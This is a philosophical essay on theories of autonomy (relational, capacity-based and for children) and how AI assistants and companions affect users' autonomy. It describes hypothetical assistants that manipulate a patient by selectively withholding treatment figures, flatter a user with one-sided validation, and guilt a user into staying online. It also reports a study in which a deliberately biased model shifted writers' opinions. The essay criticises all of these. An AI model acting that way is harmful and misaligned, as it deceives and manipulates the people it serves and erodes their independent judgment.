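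Catriona Mackenzie suggests that these theorists are describing different dimensions of autonomy. Self-determination, Oshana's focus, is having the opportunities to make and carry out important decisions. The voluntary slave lacks it. Self-governance is having the skills to make and carry out such decisions, and much of the procedural literature is about those skills. Self-authorisation, which the doctor's wife lacks, is regarding oneself as entitled to decide.

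An assistant could strengthen one of these dimensions while weakening another. If it finds a woman a flat, a solicitor and a bank account, she gains self-determination. But if she comes away convinced that she could never have managed without it, she loses self-authorisation. Mackenzie's scheme makes this easier to describe, but it doesn't show how to weigh the gain against the loss. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the scheme also leaves open whether someone who has only one of the three dimensions could be fully autonomous.

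### Wanting what one can get

Jon Elster used the fable of the fox and the grapes to describe what philosophers now call adaptive preferences. The fox can't reach the grapes, so he decides he doesn't want them. Elster thought people do this unconsciously, to avoid the discomfort of wanting what they can't have. Martha Nussbaum also counts preferences formed by lifelong habit as adaptive. She describes Vasanti, an Indian woman who thought her husband's violence was painful and bad, but also part of a woman's lot.

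Not everyone who complies with an oppressive custom has stopped wanting what it denies them. Uma Narayan describes Sufi Pirzadi women in India who live in partial seclusion and veil in public. They say openly that this limits their education and makes them dependent on men, but they also value what it brings them, including a higher standing than other Muslim women. They still want what they give up, and have made a bargain whose terms they can explain.

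Stoljar argues that some norms defeat autonomy even when a woman endorses them. In Khader's summary of the argument, women do not act autonomously when they are governed by an internalised oppressive norm, such as the belief that a woman's worth lies mainly in her beauty. A relational theorist might want so strong a claim because of cases like Benson's student. Benson thinks the student might pass Christman's test, because she learned the norm so thoroughly that she would use it to judge how she acquired it.

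Marilyn Friedman, who holds a procedural view, accepts that a woman can autonomously stay with a violent husband if she does so because of the religious norms she cares about most deeply. Friedman considers this choice less autonomous than one to reject norms that devalue autonomy. Khader challenges Stoljar by comparing a girl who has absorbed the belief that women shouldn't earn money with a boy who has absorbed the belief that he should because he is a boy. Both beliefs came from ordinary upbringing, so if upbringing defeats the girl's autonomy, it should defeat the boy's too.

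Stoljar could answer that the girl's norm demeans her and the boy's doesn't demean him. That is a real difference in the content of the norms, and it shows that the girl's norm is unjust, but it is much less clear that it shows whether her choice is her own.

### Perfectionism and the feminist case against

Christman (2004) had made a related charge, that Oshana builds an ideal of equality into the definition of autonomy, so that someone content with her place in a hierarchy can't be autonomous whatever she thinks about it. He calls this perfectionism, and Oshana accepts the label in a sense. Humphries (2025), in *Defending Relational Autonomy*, also accepts it, but thinks the perfectionism is too "thin" to worry about. Humphries answers the complaint that Oshana's standard leaves many people without autonomy by saying that they do lack it, and that this is a problem with the world rather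 than with the theory. Benson's view is less open to the charge of perfectionism, since he doesn't require people to hold an egalitarian view of their own worth.

Khader objects on feminist grounds. Calling a choice autonomous ordinarily gives others a reason to let it stand, she argues, so if oppressed people are less autonomous by definition, others have less reason to defer to them than to their oppressors. She imagines a teenage girl who leaves school and accepts the husband her parents propose, because there are no decent jobs for girls who finish school and marriage offers some security. An official who thinks she lacks autonomy has little reason to find out why she is leaving. If he also thinks autonomy consists in opportunities, he may believe that blocking the marriage helps her do what she wants.

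Autonomy also serves as an ideal of character, and Khader thinks constitutive accounts are a bad guide there too. Lydia, a lawyer and a woman of colour, straightens her hair and asserts herself only indirectly at work, because colleagues may otherwise think her unprofessional or hostile. If an autonomous person acts as an equal would in a fair society, Lydia should stop and accept the damage to her career. If an autonomous person makes the most of the opportunities her own society offers, Lydia should keep complying with a racist standard.

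Oshana replies that social conditions reduce people's autonomy, while a definition has no effect on them. Khader answers that we have some choice of definitions and should consider what people will do with them. Stoljar asks only that women have "freedom to do otherwise" than follow oppressive norms, and doesn't want anyone to force them to use it. But the usual argument against force is respect for autonomy, and Khader thinks that anyone who accepts this definition can no longer use that argument.

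Mackenzie's dimensions seem more promising, because they would let an official say that the girl lacks opportunities without casting doubt on her judgment. Khader responds that somebody still has to decide which dimension takes priority when they conflict. If Mackenzie chooses self-governance, it begins to look as though self-governance was the core of autonomy all along. Khader is right only about how autonomy is defined, since an official can list the girl's missing opportunities without ranking the dimensions.

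Khader has good reason not to infer from "her circumstances limit her" that "her word counts for less", though whether a relational account ever justifies interference is a separate question. The girl's circumstances are still a reason for schools and employers to change. Similarly, a developer can ask whether its product makes users dependent on its goodwill or less sure of their authority to decide for themselves, and change the product if it does. It doesn't have to judge whether a particular user is too oppressed to be taken at her word. Applied this way, the relational conditions constrain the assistant and its developer without restricting the user's choices.

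### Whether an assistant can give recognition

Carolyn McLeod thinks autonomy requires justified trust in oneself. She describes a woman named Anna who miscarries at six weeks. People tell women in her position that the miscarriage was "a blessing in disguise". Because nobody treats Anna's grief as reasonable, she begins to doubt her ability to say what she feels. Mackenzie argues more generally that people can keep seeing themselves as entitled to speak only if others also see them that way.

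Suppose Anna tells an assistant about the miscarriage, and it replies that her grief makes sense. If recognition matters only as a cause of autonomy, the reply may do her good, and experiments can test whether it does. If recognition is part of autonomy, it also matters who gives it. A stranger who tells a refugee "you're one of us now" may cheer her up, but he can't make her a citizen. Similarly, an assistant can express recognition but may have no standing to give it. One reason to think so is the claim in *The Intercepted Self* that an assistant, unlike a human secretary, has no position or context of its own and exists only in relation to the user's.

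The merit of an objection, by contrast, does not depend on who raises it, and people have long tested their convictions against books by dead authors. An assistant that asks the fundamentalist woman hard questions can give her real practice in answering them. Westlund's condition is therefore the easiest of the four for an assistant to support, provided it is willing to disagree.

AI companions are assistants that companies sell as friends or partners, though they often aren't. In *How AI Companions Influence Who You Take Yourself to Be*, Leuenberger summarises her article *Who Am I When You're a Bot?* (2026), which starts from the fact that people learn who they are partly from how others react to them. She sees real benefits in companions, because people can tell them things that would be embarrassing to tell a friend and try out ways of being that they aren't ready to show anyone. But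 a man who is cruel to his companion doesn't face anger, and may conclude that his behaviour is tolerable. A companion also has only the information he chooses to give it, which makes it hard for it to correct him when he deceives himself.

### The company outside the conversation

Even if an AI companion had a mind of its own, a company's power to rewrite it would be a further problem. Lange (2026), in *Unilateral Relationship Revision Power in Human-AI Companion Interaction*, argues that the norms of friendship presuppose three things: that what each friend contributes comes from that friend and not from an outsider's specifications, that no outsider can alter at will how either friend behaves, and that no outsider can replace one of them while the friendship supposedly continues. AI companions meet none of these conditions. In February 2023, Luka removed erotic roleplay from its companion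 app Replika, and users found that their partners of months or years seemed "cold" and "distant".

Lange compares the arrangement to *Cyrano de Bergerac*, in which Cyrano hides under a balcony and feeds Christian the words that win Roxane. Even if Roxane knew, she couldn't hold Christian to words that weren't his, and speaking to him wouldn't be speaking to Cyrano. For the same reason, Lange thinks telling users that a company is in charge isn't enough. A nanny's position is different because parents can dismiss her or ask her to be stricter about bedtime, but they can't rewrite her temperament overnight.

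He concludes that there is a strong reason, which other considerations can outweigh, not to design products that invite the expectations of friendship under these conditions. One might object that companies do answer to their users. In April 2025, for example, OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering and withdrew the change within days. Lange replies that reversing a change is another use of the same power. That is true, but public pressure did limit OpenAI's power, whereas it wouldn't limit a slave owner's.

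Lange's argument is about false expectations, and he says explicitly that it doesn't rest on domination. Making it an argument about autonomy requires something like Oshana's condition, and the result then depends heavily on the user. Someone who asks a companion for recipes has given its maker no power over anything important, but a widower who confides in nobody else has given the maker some power over how he gets through the day.

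### The four behaviours

Relational theorists would object most to the *one-sided validation*. Leila's sister saw the same events and can tell her where she is wrong, but by calling the sister selfish, the assistant gives Leila a reason not to listen. The sister's view is also the assistant's only check on Leila's account. Still, if Leila has always assumed that daughters don't get to complain, hearing that her exhaustion matters could strengthen the self-regard Benson describes. The assistant can tell her that without judging her sister. It might say that years of caring alone would wear anyone out, and then ask what her sister said. McLeod's requirement that self-trust be justified also supports asking, since Leila has no grounds yet for trusting her version of the row completely.

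The *selective persuasion* leaves Marta's authority over her treatment intact, so Oshana's condition barely applies to it. Raz's does apply, because if the assistant manipulated her, she has lost independence in this decision even though she has the same options as before. Westlund's account helps explain why the persuasion was disrespectful. Marta had made a decision, and the assistant could have challenged her to defend it by giving her the real figures and asking whether so small a benefit was worth anything to her. Instead it left her unable to answer the first question another cellist would ask. Mentioning the wedding was not wrong in itself, because a choice to accept treatment for the sake of someone you love can be fully your own. But Marta hadn't offered the wedding as a reason, and the assistant used her affection for Inês to make up for weak figures.

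No relational theorist would say that Tom loses his autonomy when the *farewell appeal* keeps him for another twenty minutes. The relational objection is to the kind of claim the appeal makes on him. A friend's "I'll miss you" gives Tom a small reason to stay. On Lange's analysis, nobody in this conversation stands behind the words, while a company outside it may gain from the extra time. On a procedural account, the appeal was harmless if Tom had set up the companion to complain when he leaves. Lange would still object, because users choose a persona within limits that the company sets and can change. His objection would lapse only if Tom controlled the companion himself, for example by running it on his own computer. The harm would be greater if the companion made the appeal every night and Tom began leaving his friends early to get home to it, though only studies of companion use can show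 how often that happens.

The *personal verdict* usually passed the procedural tests because the woman asked for it, but it does worse on relational accounts. If she resembles the Deferential Wife, "Yes" replaces her husband's judgment with the assistant's, and when her mother asks why she left, she can only say that the assistant told her to. If she knows her own mind and wants a second opinion, the same answer does little harm, and refusing to give one would treat her as unfit to hear it. An assistant can't easily tell which woman it is talking to, but it can give its opinion with reasons and ask what it has missed.

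The assistant should also take her reasons for staying seriously. She may have correctly judged that she would lose the house if she left, and Khader warns that an outsider could mistake this judgment for weakness. Oshana and Raz would have the assistant look at her circumstances at home. Advice about tenancy, money and custody gives her a way to leave, which she can use or not.

### Other ties, disagreement and the owner's power

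An assistant that follows these accounts supports a user's other relationships, more through practical help than through reminders to see friends. It can help Leila write to her sister or help Marta prepare questions for her oncologist. It has to be selective, because not every relationship supports autonomy. The doctor taught his wife to distrust herself, so the assistant would do better to suggest that she talk to someone he doesn't control than to send her back to him. It also shouldn't lecture people about spending time with a companion. Leuenberger notes that they often already face shame and stigma, which make it harder for them to feel at ease with who they are.

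It also invites disagreement and is willing to disagree. Leuenberger recommends letting users adjust how agreeable a companion is. That respects their choice, but the people who most need a critic may be the least likely to make their companion less agreeable. A default that includes some honest disagreement would help those who never open the settings.

On a procedural account, informed consent is enough for the user who lets an assistant make every appointment to remain autonomous. On Oshana's relational account, the user's autonomy depends on whether she can take the decisions back, since the voluntary slave consented too. Unlike the slave, the user can dismiss the assistant whenever she likes. That difference is large, but it shrinks if her records exist only inside the product and nobody else knows how her affairs work. A developer should therefore let her export her records in a form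 that she or a rival's assistant can use.

The company that owns a companion also needs limits. Muldoon and Parke argue in *Cruel companionship* (2025) that some companions are designed to deepen users' dependence, often harming their wellbeing, and every relational account gives a reason against doing this. Lange proposes three further duties. A company shouldn't let a companion say "I'll always be here for you" unless it is willing to honor the commitment this conveys. It should keep commercial interests out of decisions about changing the companion, with independent review of updates and restrictions on making money from intimate disclosures. And it should give users notice and time to opt out before it changes a companion's personality.

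Lange extends these duties, in a weaker form, to general assistants whose makers can foresee that people will confide in them. He concedes that the duties only partly make up for the lack of answerability. A company that gives a month's notice can still make the change, and the widower has nobody to take it up with in the conversation where he came to rely on the AI.

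## Capacity-based accounts: autonomy as the ability to decide

The Deferential Wife and the widower who confides in his AI companion can both follow an argument and make up their minds. Philosophers disagree about whether they live autonomously, though both can clearly make decisions. Doctors often face a more basic question. When a patient refuses an operation, his surgeon may need to know that same afternoon whether he is able to make that decision.

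In the second half of the twentieth century, doctors came to need their patients' informed consent, so they also needed a fair way to tell who could give it. Capacity-based accounts developed around this need. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision-Making Capacity*, the notion of capacity developed largely without philosophical theories of autonomy. Those theories were too abstract to guide a test and would have disqualified too many ordinary decisions. It is therefore an open question whether a decision that passes a test of capacity is autonomous.

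### Autonomous enough

Faden and Beauchamp (1986), in *A History and Theory of Informed Consent*, tried to connect consent with autonomy by analysing autonomous actions rather than autonomous people. In their view, a person acts autonomously if she acts intentionally, understands what she is doing, and is free of controlling influences.

In *Respect for Autonomy*, a chapter of their textbook on biomedical ethics, Beauchamp and Childress argue that an act is either intentional or not, depending on whether it matches the person's own idea of what she is doing. The man who signed a petition for a road he opposed did not intentionally support the road. Understanding and freedom from control come in degrees, since a patient can grasp more or less of what an operation involves, and a threat can be more or less severe. People almost never understand everything or escape all influence, so the theory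 requires only a "substantial" degree of each. How much is substantial depends on the kind of decision, such as whether to have surgery or which university to attend.

Someone can have the capacity to act autonomously and not use it. A patient who signs a consent form without reading it may be autonomously trusting her doctor, but she has not autonomously authorised the procedure. Conversely, a patient in a psychiatric hospital who can't look after himself may still choose his meals and phone his friends autonomously.

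These conditions are much easier to meet than Frankfurt's. Beauchamp and Childress mention a shopper who picks out a tasty snack but has never reflected on her desire for snacks, and a man who cheats on his wife while wishing he weren't that kind of person. They count both as acting autonomously, because they want a theory that protects the everyday choices of ordinary people.

Walker (2008), in *Medical Ethics Needs a New View of Autonomy*, thinks the theory leaves out self-rule itself. She imagines William, who has had knee surgery and may never walk properly again unless he does his exercises. He agrees they are worth the trouble but never gets round to them. Tim, who is 30, refuses treatment for a curable cancer because he has lost his taste for living. A psychiatrist finds no depression and expects the mood to pass within a year or so, and Tim admits he would have chosen differently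 a month ago. Both men understand their situation and nobody is controlling them, yet Walker thinks neither is governing himself. She also concludes that a better notion of autonomy would not tell doctors which choices to accept.

Walker is probably right about William, but nobody would force him to do his exercises. Although the three conditions describe self-government poorly, they give a reasonable rule for when other people must not interfere. An assistant may need to know more than that rule, because William might ask it to help him keep up his exercises.

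### Four abilities and one refusal

Appelbaum and Grisso (1988), in *Assessing patients' capacities to consent to treatment*, found four abilities in the legal standards for competence, a word many writers on medical decisions use interchangeably with "capacity". A patient has to be able to express a choice, understand the relevant information, appreciate what it means for her own situation, and reason with it. A patient may understand the information without appreciating it if, for example, she can repeat everything a doctor says about cancer but doesn't believe that she has it.

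*Assessment of Patients' Competence to Consent to Treatment* (Appelbaum, 2007) describes a 75-year-old woman with diabetes and a gangrenous foot ulcer. Her doctors recommend amputating the leg below the knee. She refuses because she feels she has lived long enough and wants to die with her body whole. Her internist has noticed increasing confusion over the past year, and she appears to be depressed.

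Her doctor might first check whether she can settle on a choice. She has said no, but if she says yes tomorrow and no the day after, she hasn't yet expressed a choice anyone can act on. To test her understanding, he could ask her to explain in her own words what is wrong with her foot and what will probably happen with and without the operation. If her confusion comes and goes, he should ask her at a time when she is thinking most clearly.

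Appreciation is harder to judge. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes another elderly woman, who could repeat her surgeons' warning that her gangrenous feet might kill her, but talked about what she would do once they had healed. Appelbaum's patient talks about dying, which suggests that she believes the warning. Depression could still impair her appreciation. *Beyond Cognition* (Bursztajn, Harding and colleagues) reports that patients with major mood disorders can understand a drug's risks and benefits yet fail to appreciate the benefits. If she is refusing because she is certain nothing could make her life better, her doctor should look into that before he accepts her refusal.

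Her reasoning seems sound, since she wants an intact body more than a longer life and refusing the operation serves that aim. The doctor may find the aim strange, but most tests of capacity, like content-neutral accounts of autonomy, are meant to be neutral about values. If she has all four abilities, he must accept her refusal.

### What the MacArthur studies found

In *The MacArthur Treatment Competence Study. III*, Grisso and Appelbaum (1995) measured these abilities in 249 hospital patients with schizophrenia, major depression or heart disease. They matched each patient with a healthy person of the same gender and race and of similar age, education and occupation.

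To test understanding, researchers asked people to explain five paragraphs about a disorder and its treatments in their own words. To test appreciation, they asked patients whether they agreed with statements about their own disorder and the chance that treatment would help. Patients lost marks for denying documented symptoms, or for insisting that treatment was useless even when asked to imagine a case where their reason for thinking so no longer applied. To test reasoning, researchers asked people to recommend a treatment for an imaginary patient and explain why, then scored whether they had compared the options and considered the consequences. They also gave short problems about probability and consistency of preference. A single item tested whether people could choose a treatment, and 5% of patients could not.

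The table gives the share of each group with impaired scores on the three main tests, and the share with adequate scores on every test they took.

| Group | Impaired understanding | Impaired reasoning | Impaired appreciation | Adequate on every test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schizophrenia | 28% | 24% | 23% | 48% |
| Depression | 5% | 8% | 12% | 76% |
| Heart disease | 7% | 0% | 2% | 88% |
| Healthy comparison groups | 2% | 2% | not tested | 96% |

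A diagnosis is a poor substitute for a test, because about half the patients with schizophrenia scored adequately on every measure. The percentages don't show how many patients were unable to decide. Grisso and Appelbaum set the cut-offs for understanding and reasoning so that fewer than 5% of any healthy group would fall below them, so a low score is unusual but doesn't necessarily mean that a patient can't decide. They also think they underestimated the problem, because doctors kept some of the most disturbed patients out of the study.

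*Comparison of standards for assessing patients' capacities to make treatment decisions*, an analysis of the same groups, found that different tests identified different people as impaired and that no standard was simply a stricter version of another. Whether a patient counts as impaired can therefore depend on which ability a court or hospital chooses to test.

The way researchers presented the information also mattered. When they repeated it one paragraph at a time, the average understanding score rose from 4.7 to 6.2 out of 10 for patients with schizophrenia, and from 6.1 to 8.4 for their healthy counterparts. Some of the gain may have come from hearing the information twice. Still, someone who fails to understand an explanation may only need a better one, which an assistant can easily supply.

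The four abilities seem necessary for deciding, but a study of young women with anorexia gives good reason to doubt that they are always sufficient. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy recounts that the ten women Tan, Hope and Stewart studied scored about as well as healthy people on a later clinical version of the MacArthur tests. Most still intended to lose weight. "Although I didn't mind dying, I really didn't want to," one explained, but losing weight was "the main thing". Tan and her colleagues suggest that such values come from the illness and can undermine capacity. That is plausible, but doctors partly define anorexia by the value patients place on thinness, so calling the illness the cause of that value explains very little. It also doesn't show how the value damages the ability to decide.

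### Why the required level might rise with risk

The law traditionally treated competence as a single trait, so someone who couldn't manage an estate could also lose the right to marry or make medical decisions. Doctors now assess capacity for one decision at one time, because some decisions are harder than others and a patient who is drowsy after her medication may think clearly before the next dose. The answer must still be yes or no, because it determines whether the patient or someone else has the final say.

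Allen Buchanan and Dan Brock argued in *Deciding for Others* (1989) that the ability a patient needs to decide for herself should rise with the risk of her choice. Doctors test capacity because they want to protect people who can't look after their own interests, as well as respect people's freedom to choose. Any threshold therefore risks either overruling someone who could have decided or leaving someone who couldn't to a bad decision. Buchanan and Brock would set a higher threshold for dangerous choices because the second mistake is worse in those cases. A child might then be competent to decide about a tranquilliser but not about surgery.

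On Buchanan and Brock's view, a patient might be competent to accept a low-risk, life-saving drug but not to refuse it, because refusing is more dangerous. In *Do we need a threshold conception of competence?*, Den Hartogh reports that the philosopher Mark Wicclair finds this asymmetry unacceptable. If a patient may make only the choice his doctor approves of, it is hard to see how he is deciding for himself.

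Supporters of the rising standard disagree about how to reply. *Should Assessments of Decision-Making Capacity Be Risk-Sensitive?*, a systematic review, found that some accept the odd result and others treat consent and refusal as two separate decisions. Den Hartogh points out that getting a sum wrong is some evidence that a person can't do it, whereas getting it right usually shows that he can. A refusal might similarly be evidence of incapacity. But this argument works only where one decision is clearly right, which isn't the case for Appelbaum's patient.

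Beauchamp and Childress give a better reply, which is that risk should change how much evidence of capacity we require, but not how much capacity a patient needs. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a cookery student who makes a perfect omelette nine times out of ten. Her ability is the same whether failure would mean losing her breakfast or a place at chef school, though the school might reasonably want to watch her make several. A doctor can likewise ask more questions before accepting a dangerous refusal, without claiming that refusing takes more ability than consenting.

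This doesn't remove the asymmetry completely. If the evidence about a patient remains unclear, the doctor may still act on the patient's yes and not on his no. But the difference now reflects the doctor's uncertainty, and more evidence could remove it.

The evidence rule also applies to dangerous consent, which doctors are more likely to overlook. Grisso and Appelbaum note that doctors usually question capacity only when a patient refuses the treatment they recommend. About 7% of psychiatric inpatients refuse treatment, but far more of those with schizophrenia had impaired scores, so most of the impaired patients must be agreeing to treatment. An assistant that questioned capacity only when users rejected its advice would make the same error. It should check capacity most carefully when a mistake would do the most harm, whether or not the user agrees with its advice.

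### Autonomy as a set of skills

A test of capacity assesses whether someone can make a particular decision now. Diana Meyers, in *Self, Society, and Personal Choice* (1989), was interested in what allows people to run their lives well over many years. She argued that people are autonomous when they use a set of coordinated skills to find out what they are like, decide what they want to become, and act accordingly. These skills include introspection, memory, imagination, reasoning, communication and the ability to carry out a resolution. People learn them by using them and can lose them through disuse.

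On this view, even adults who would pass every test of capacity can be more or less autonomous. Meyers thought that girls' upbringing often encouraged some of the skills and neglected others, so a woman might become good at reading her own feelings but get little practice in acting on them. Racine, Kusch and colleagues (2021) also divide autonomy into component abilities in *Making autonomy an instrument*, and hope that learning more about those abilities will help people become more autonomous.

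In *Autonomy by Design*, Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez (2025) apply a related idea to people who make decisions with AI support. They divide autonomy within a field of skill, such as medical diagnosis, into two parts. Skilled competence is the ability to make informed judgments in the field, and authentic value-formation is the ability to form values there that are really one's own.

AI can weaken people's competence even while they are using it, because its failures are hard to notice. A cracked shovel looks and feels wrong, and a radiologist can see when a patient has moved during a scan, but a wrong answer from an AI system may look exactly like a right one. Users then have little basis for deciding when to rely on the system and when to stop and think, so they can feel certain without good reason.

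Competence can also fade over time. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had worked mainly with audit software were worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience. Other research found that doctors lost confidence in their own diagnoses after relying on decision support. In another experiment, students gave better feedback on each other's work with an AI tool than they did after researchers took it away. That shows the tool was useful, but not that using it made the students worse than they would otherwise have been. None of these studies measured people's ability to make decisions about their own lives, so it is a guess, though a reasonable one, that the same decline could affect decisions about marriages and careers.

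The evidence on value-formation is more direct, though it comes from short experiments. In one, people wrote about whether social media is good for society, using a language model that its designers had biased toward one side. The writers tended to adopt the model's bias in their posts and in the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched what they already thought, and 30% when it didn't. Buijsman and colleagues argue that a change in someone's values is authentic only if she could in principle become aware of it, since otherwise she can't judge whether it fits who she is. Christman's historical test depends on how she would judge the change if she did know about it. The idea that small shifts accumulate over years of use is still a hypothesis.

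Losing a skill is often a fair exchange. Calculators have made people worse at mental arithmetic, and few of them mind. Buijsman and colleagues also accept that a programmer may lose some ability to write code alone if she produces better code with an assistant. They worry more about people losing control over their decisions and values. One reason to agree is that a user has to judge for herself whether the assistant is serving her well, because she can't safely leave that judgment to the assistant.

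Buijsman and colleagues recommend giving people and AI systems separate tasks where possible, because people who only check a machine's work get little practice. In a Swedish study of breast screening, one radiologist and an AI system examined scans independently, and either could refer a woman for more tests. Together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the radiologist still did the whole job. Where people and AI have to share a task, Buijsman and colleagues suggest regular practice without the AI, and warnings when a case is unlike those the system learned from. They also propose small deliberate interruptions that prompt people to reflect, but say these need more testing.

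### How the two views judge the four behaviours

The threshold view and the skills view agree most about the *selective persuasion*. Marta has the capacity to understand her treatment, but the assistant prevented her from using it, so she didn't know how small the benefit was or what the drugs could do to her playing. She booked the chemotherapy intentionally but without substantial understanding, so she didn't autonomously authorise it. *Informed consent, autonomy, false beliefs and ignorance* argues against the general claim that ignorance compromises autonomy. But Marta was ignorant because the assistant chose what to tell her in order to change her mind, which also casts doubt on her freedom from control.

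On the threshold view, the assistant could have corrected this by giving her the missing facts and asking her to explain the choice in her own words. The skills view adds that she missed a chance to practise weighing a small benefit against a risk to her playing. One missed chance makes little difference to her skills, so the main wrong concerns this decision.

The *farewell appeal* raises no problem about capacity, because Tom knows what he is doing when he stays for another twenty minutes and could easily have closed the window. On the skills view, it might still matter if it happened every night. Going to bed when he has decided to is a small exercise in carrying out a decision, and if he usually gives in, he gets practice in abandoning his plans instead. The appeals might even strengthen his resolve if he usually says goodnight anyway, but that would be a poor reason to make them.

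Leila also passes any test of capacity, and the *one-sided validation* did not force her to do anything. A defender of the threshold view could object only if Leila then made a decision that required her sister's side of the story, such as cutting off contact. The skills view supports a stronger objection. Leila had asked whether she was unreasonable, which takes some honesty, and the assistant answered before she had examined her own conduct. It also gave no sign that it had heard only her side. This left her with the unfounded certainty that Buijsman and colleagues worry about. A user who often gets such validation may become worse at telling when she is wrong.

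The two views disagree about the *personal verdict*. Suppose the woman should leave her husband, and the assistant clearly tells her so and gives good reasons. She understands the reasons, knows that this is only advice, and leaves. On the threshold view, her choice is autonomous and the assistant has helped her make it. One of the rules Beauchamp and Childress derive from respect for autonomy is to help others make important decisions when they ask.

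Suppose that she brings the assistant every hard decision for the next ten years and it is right every time. She never has to imagine how an option would turn out or discover what she most wants. On the threshold view, nothing is wrong as long as she can still understand and weigh what it tells her. On the skills view, she may have been losing autonomy all along, although no single answer reduced it much. A user who lets an assistant make all her appointments may also be losing autonomy on the skills view, though many people could do without the skill of planning a week.

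The assistant should still answer. The woman is a capable adult with a hard decision to make, and she hasn't asked to be taught how to make it. Withholding an opinion for the sake of her skills would be paternalistic, and taking advice well is also a skill. The assistant can give its opinion with reasons, as the other accounts also suggest, and ask whether she gives the most weight to the same facts. If she says she just wants a yes or no, the assistant should give her one.

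### When capacity comes and goes

Capacity can change within hours during a crisis, a manic episode or a night of drinking. A person may then be unable to make a decision that she could make the next day, so a capacity-based account requires attention to her state at the time. It also favours keeping the decision open until she can make it.

Beauchamp and Childress describe a 28-year-old man who decided to stop kidney dialysis. He agreed with his wife and doctor that they would not restart it, even if he asked them to while in pain or confused. As he was dying, he woke in pain and asked for dialysis. His wife and doctor kept to the agreement, and he died four hours later. Beauchamp and Childress think dialysis should have been restarted, because it would have cleared his blood of waste that can affect the mind. His wife and doctor could then have asked him again, and he could still have refused.

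An assistant is much less able than that doctor to judge a person's state. A man might write at three in the morning, in a burst of long messages, that he has found the business he was born to run, and ask the assistant to help him cash in his pension. He may be manic, drunk, or excited about a good idea and unable to sleep. *High-Risk Patient Refusals in the Prehospital Setting*, which covers patients who refuse emergency care, tells crews to consider causes such as injury, illness and intoxication. Crews can look at the patient and smell his breath, but a text-based assistant has only the man's messages.

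Even specialists who meet a patient can miss incapacity. In *Clinicians' Guidelines for Assessing and Presenting Subtle Forms of Patient Incompetence*, Gutheil and Bursztajn (1986) warn that incapacity in mania and depression may be subtle enough to deceive both the assessor and the court. Beauchamp and Childress add that formal tests give variable results and that clinicians' judgments are often unreliable.

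The assistant can ask the man what he would live on if the business failed. A muddled answer would be a reason for caution, but a clear one wouldn't rule out mania, because his mood may distort his appreciation without affecting his understanding. The assistant may also know his finances only from what he says, so it can't check his beliefs against the facts the way a doctor can examine a foot. Memory of earlier conversations helps a little. If he has always been careful with money, the request is out of character, which Beauchamp and Childress treat as a reason to ask more questions. It doesn't prove that he lacks capacity, since careful people sometimes decide to take a risk.

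Under the evidence rule, the assistant should presume that an adult can decide, and look for more evidence as the possible harm grows. It could help the man write his business plan straight away, prepare the pension form without submitting it, and suggest that he reread it after he has slept. Refusing to help at all would be soft paternalism if he is manic and hard paternalism if he is not, and the assistant can't tell whether he is. If he seems to be in immediate danger, it should urge him to contact someone who can see him in person.

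A user who mentions that she has bipolar disorder hasn't shown that she can't decide for herself. But she knows far more about her episodes than an assistant could infer. While she is well, she could tell it that she stops sleeping and starts making large plans when she is becoming manic, and who it should suggest she call if that happens.

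## Accounts for children: present say and future independence

A woman with bipolar disorder can tell an assistant, while she is well, what to do when she becomes ill. A nine-year-old can't leave similar instructions, because her values were no more settled in the past than they are now. She will probably have settled values as an adult, but they will depend partly on how people treat her now.

Children are a hard case for every account of autonomy. Procedural theorists look for desires that a person would endorse on reflection, but a girl who is certain that she will be a vet may be just as certain three months later that she will be a goalkeeper. Capacity-based theorists require abilities that children have only in part. Oshana thinks that people lack autonomy if they need someone else's permission to live as they do, yet a nine-year-old should need permission for many things, because parents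 who set no limits, such as a bedtime, would be neglecting her.

Some philosophers respond by protecting the independence she will have as an adult. Others argue that she is entitled to some say already.

### An open future

Feinberg took the first approach in his 1980 essay *The Child's Right to an Open Future*, which held that children have some rights that adults don't. *Child's Right to an Open Future* (2001) explains that some of these are rights to care and protection, while others are "rights-in-trust", which adults look after until the child is old enough to use them. For example, anyone who cuts off a baby's legs has already violated her right to walk down the street later, even though she can't walk yet.

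Feinberg's main example was a 1972 case in which the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school at about fourteen. He objected to any education that prepares a child for only one way of life, and wanted courts to try to send children into adulthood with as many opportunities as possible. Bioethicists later took up the idea. Darby (2013), in *The child's right to an open future*, credits Dena Davis with developing it and asks whether it applies to circumcising boys without a medical reason. Opponents of cloning and genetic selection have also relied on it, according to *Feinberg, Mills, and the child's right to an open future* (2006).

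Feinberg saw that parents can't just ask what their daughter will want when she grows up, because they are helping to determine the answer. If they raise her to love farm life, for example, she will be grateful for it. He replied that even a small child has her own temperament and inclinations. If adults are guided by these, her own choices gradually play a larger part in making her who she is.

In a 2003 essay with almost the same title, Claudia Mills argued that nobody can give a child a fully open future and that parents shouldn't try. Options can't simply be counted, and pursuing one seriously closes others. A girl who spends a month each on the violin, chess and swimming has kept all three open in a sense, but she has lost the chance to grow up as a violinist. The Amish case has the same difficulty. A secular school prepares an Amish child for more occupations, but it doesn't also prepare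 the child for an Amish life. Mills also thought that parents who treat childhood mainly as preparation can miss what is good about it now.

Millum goes further in *No right to an open future* and finds no compelling argument for a distinctive right of this kind. He thinks any justified claims made in its name can rest on the child's interests or on her other, uncontroversial rights. Mills and Millum argue persuasively against maximising options, but Feinberg's example of the baby's legs still works because the loss is severe and permanent and leaves the child less able to choose. A single conversation with an assistant rarely causes such a loss, but an assistant that was a child's main confidant from the age of nine might, if she never learned to make friends.

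### Whose will it is

A trustee can look after a child's future and still owe her an explanation for ignoring what she wants today. Tamar Schapiro, who works in the Kantian tradition, tried to provide one in *What Is a Child?* (1999), which compares a child to a country without a constitution yet. On this view, an adult also has conflicting impulses, but she has an established way to decide between them, and the result counts as her decision. A young child doesn't, so nobody can yet identify any of her impulses as her decision. A father who takes his crying daughter home from the park therefore isn't overruling a settled will.

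For Schapiro, adults' authority over children comes with duties to help them out of this condition and to avoid prolonging it. Adults can hand over authority in one area of life at a time. Children also help themselves out of it, especially through play, when they try on characters and ways of living without committing to any. An assistant's memory could interfere with this. If a boy announces at nine that he hates maths, and the assistant is still tailoring its answers to that when he is eleven, it has treated something he was trying on as a fact about him.

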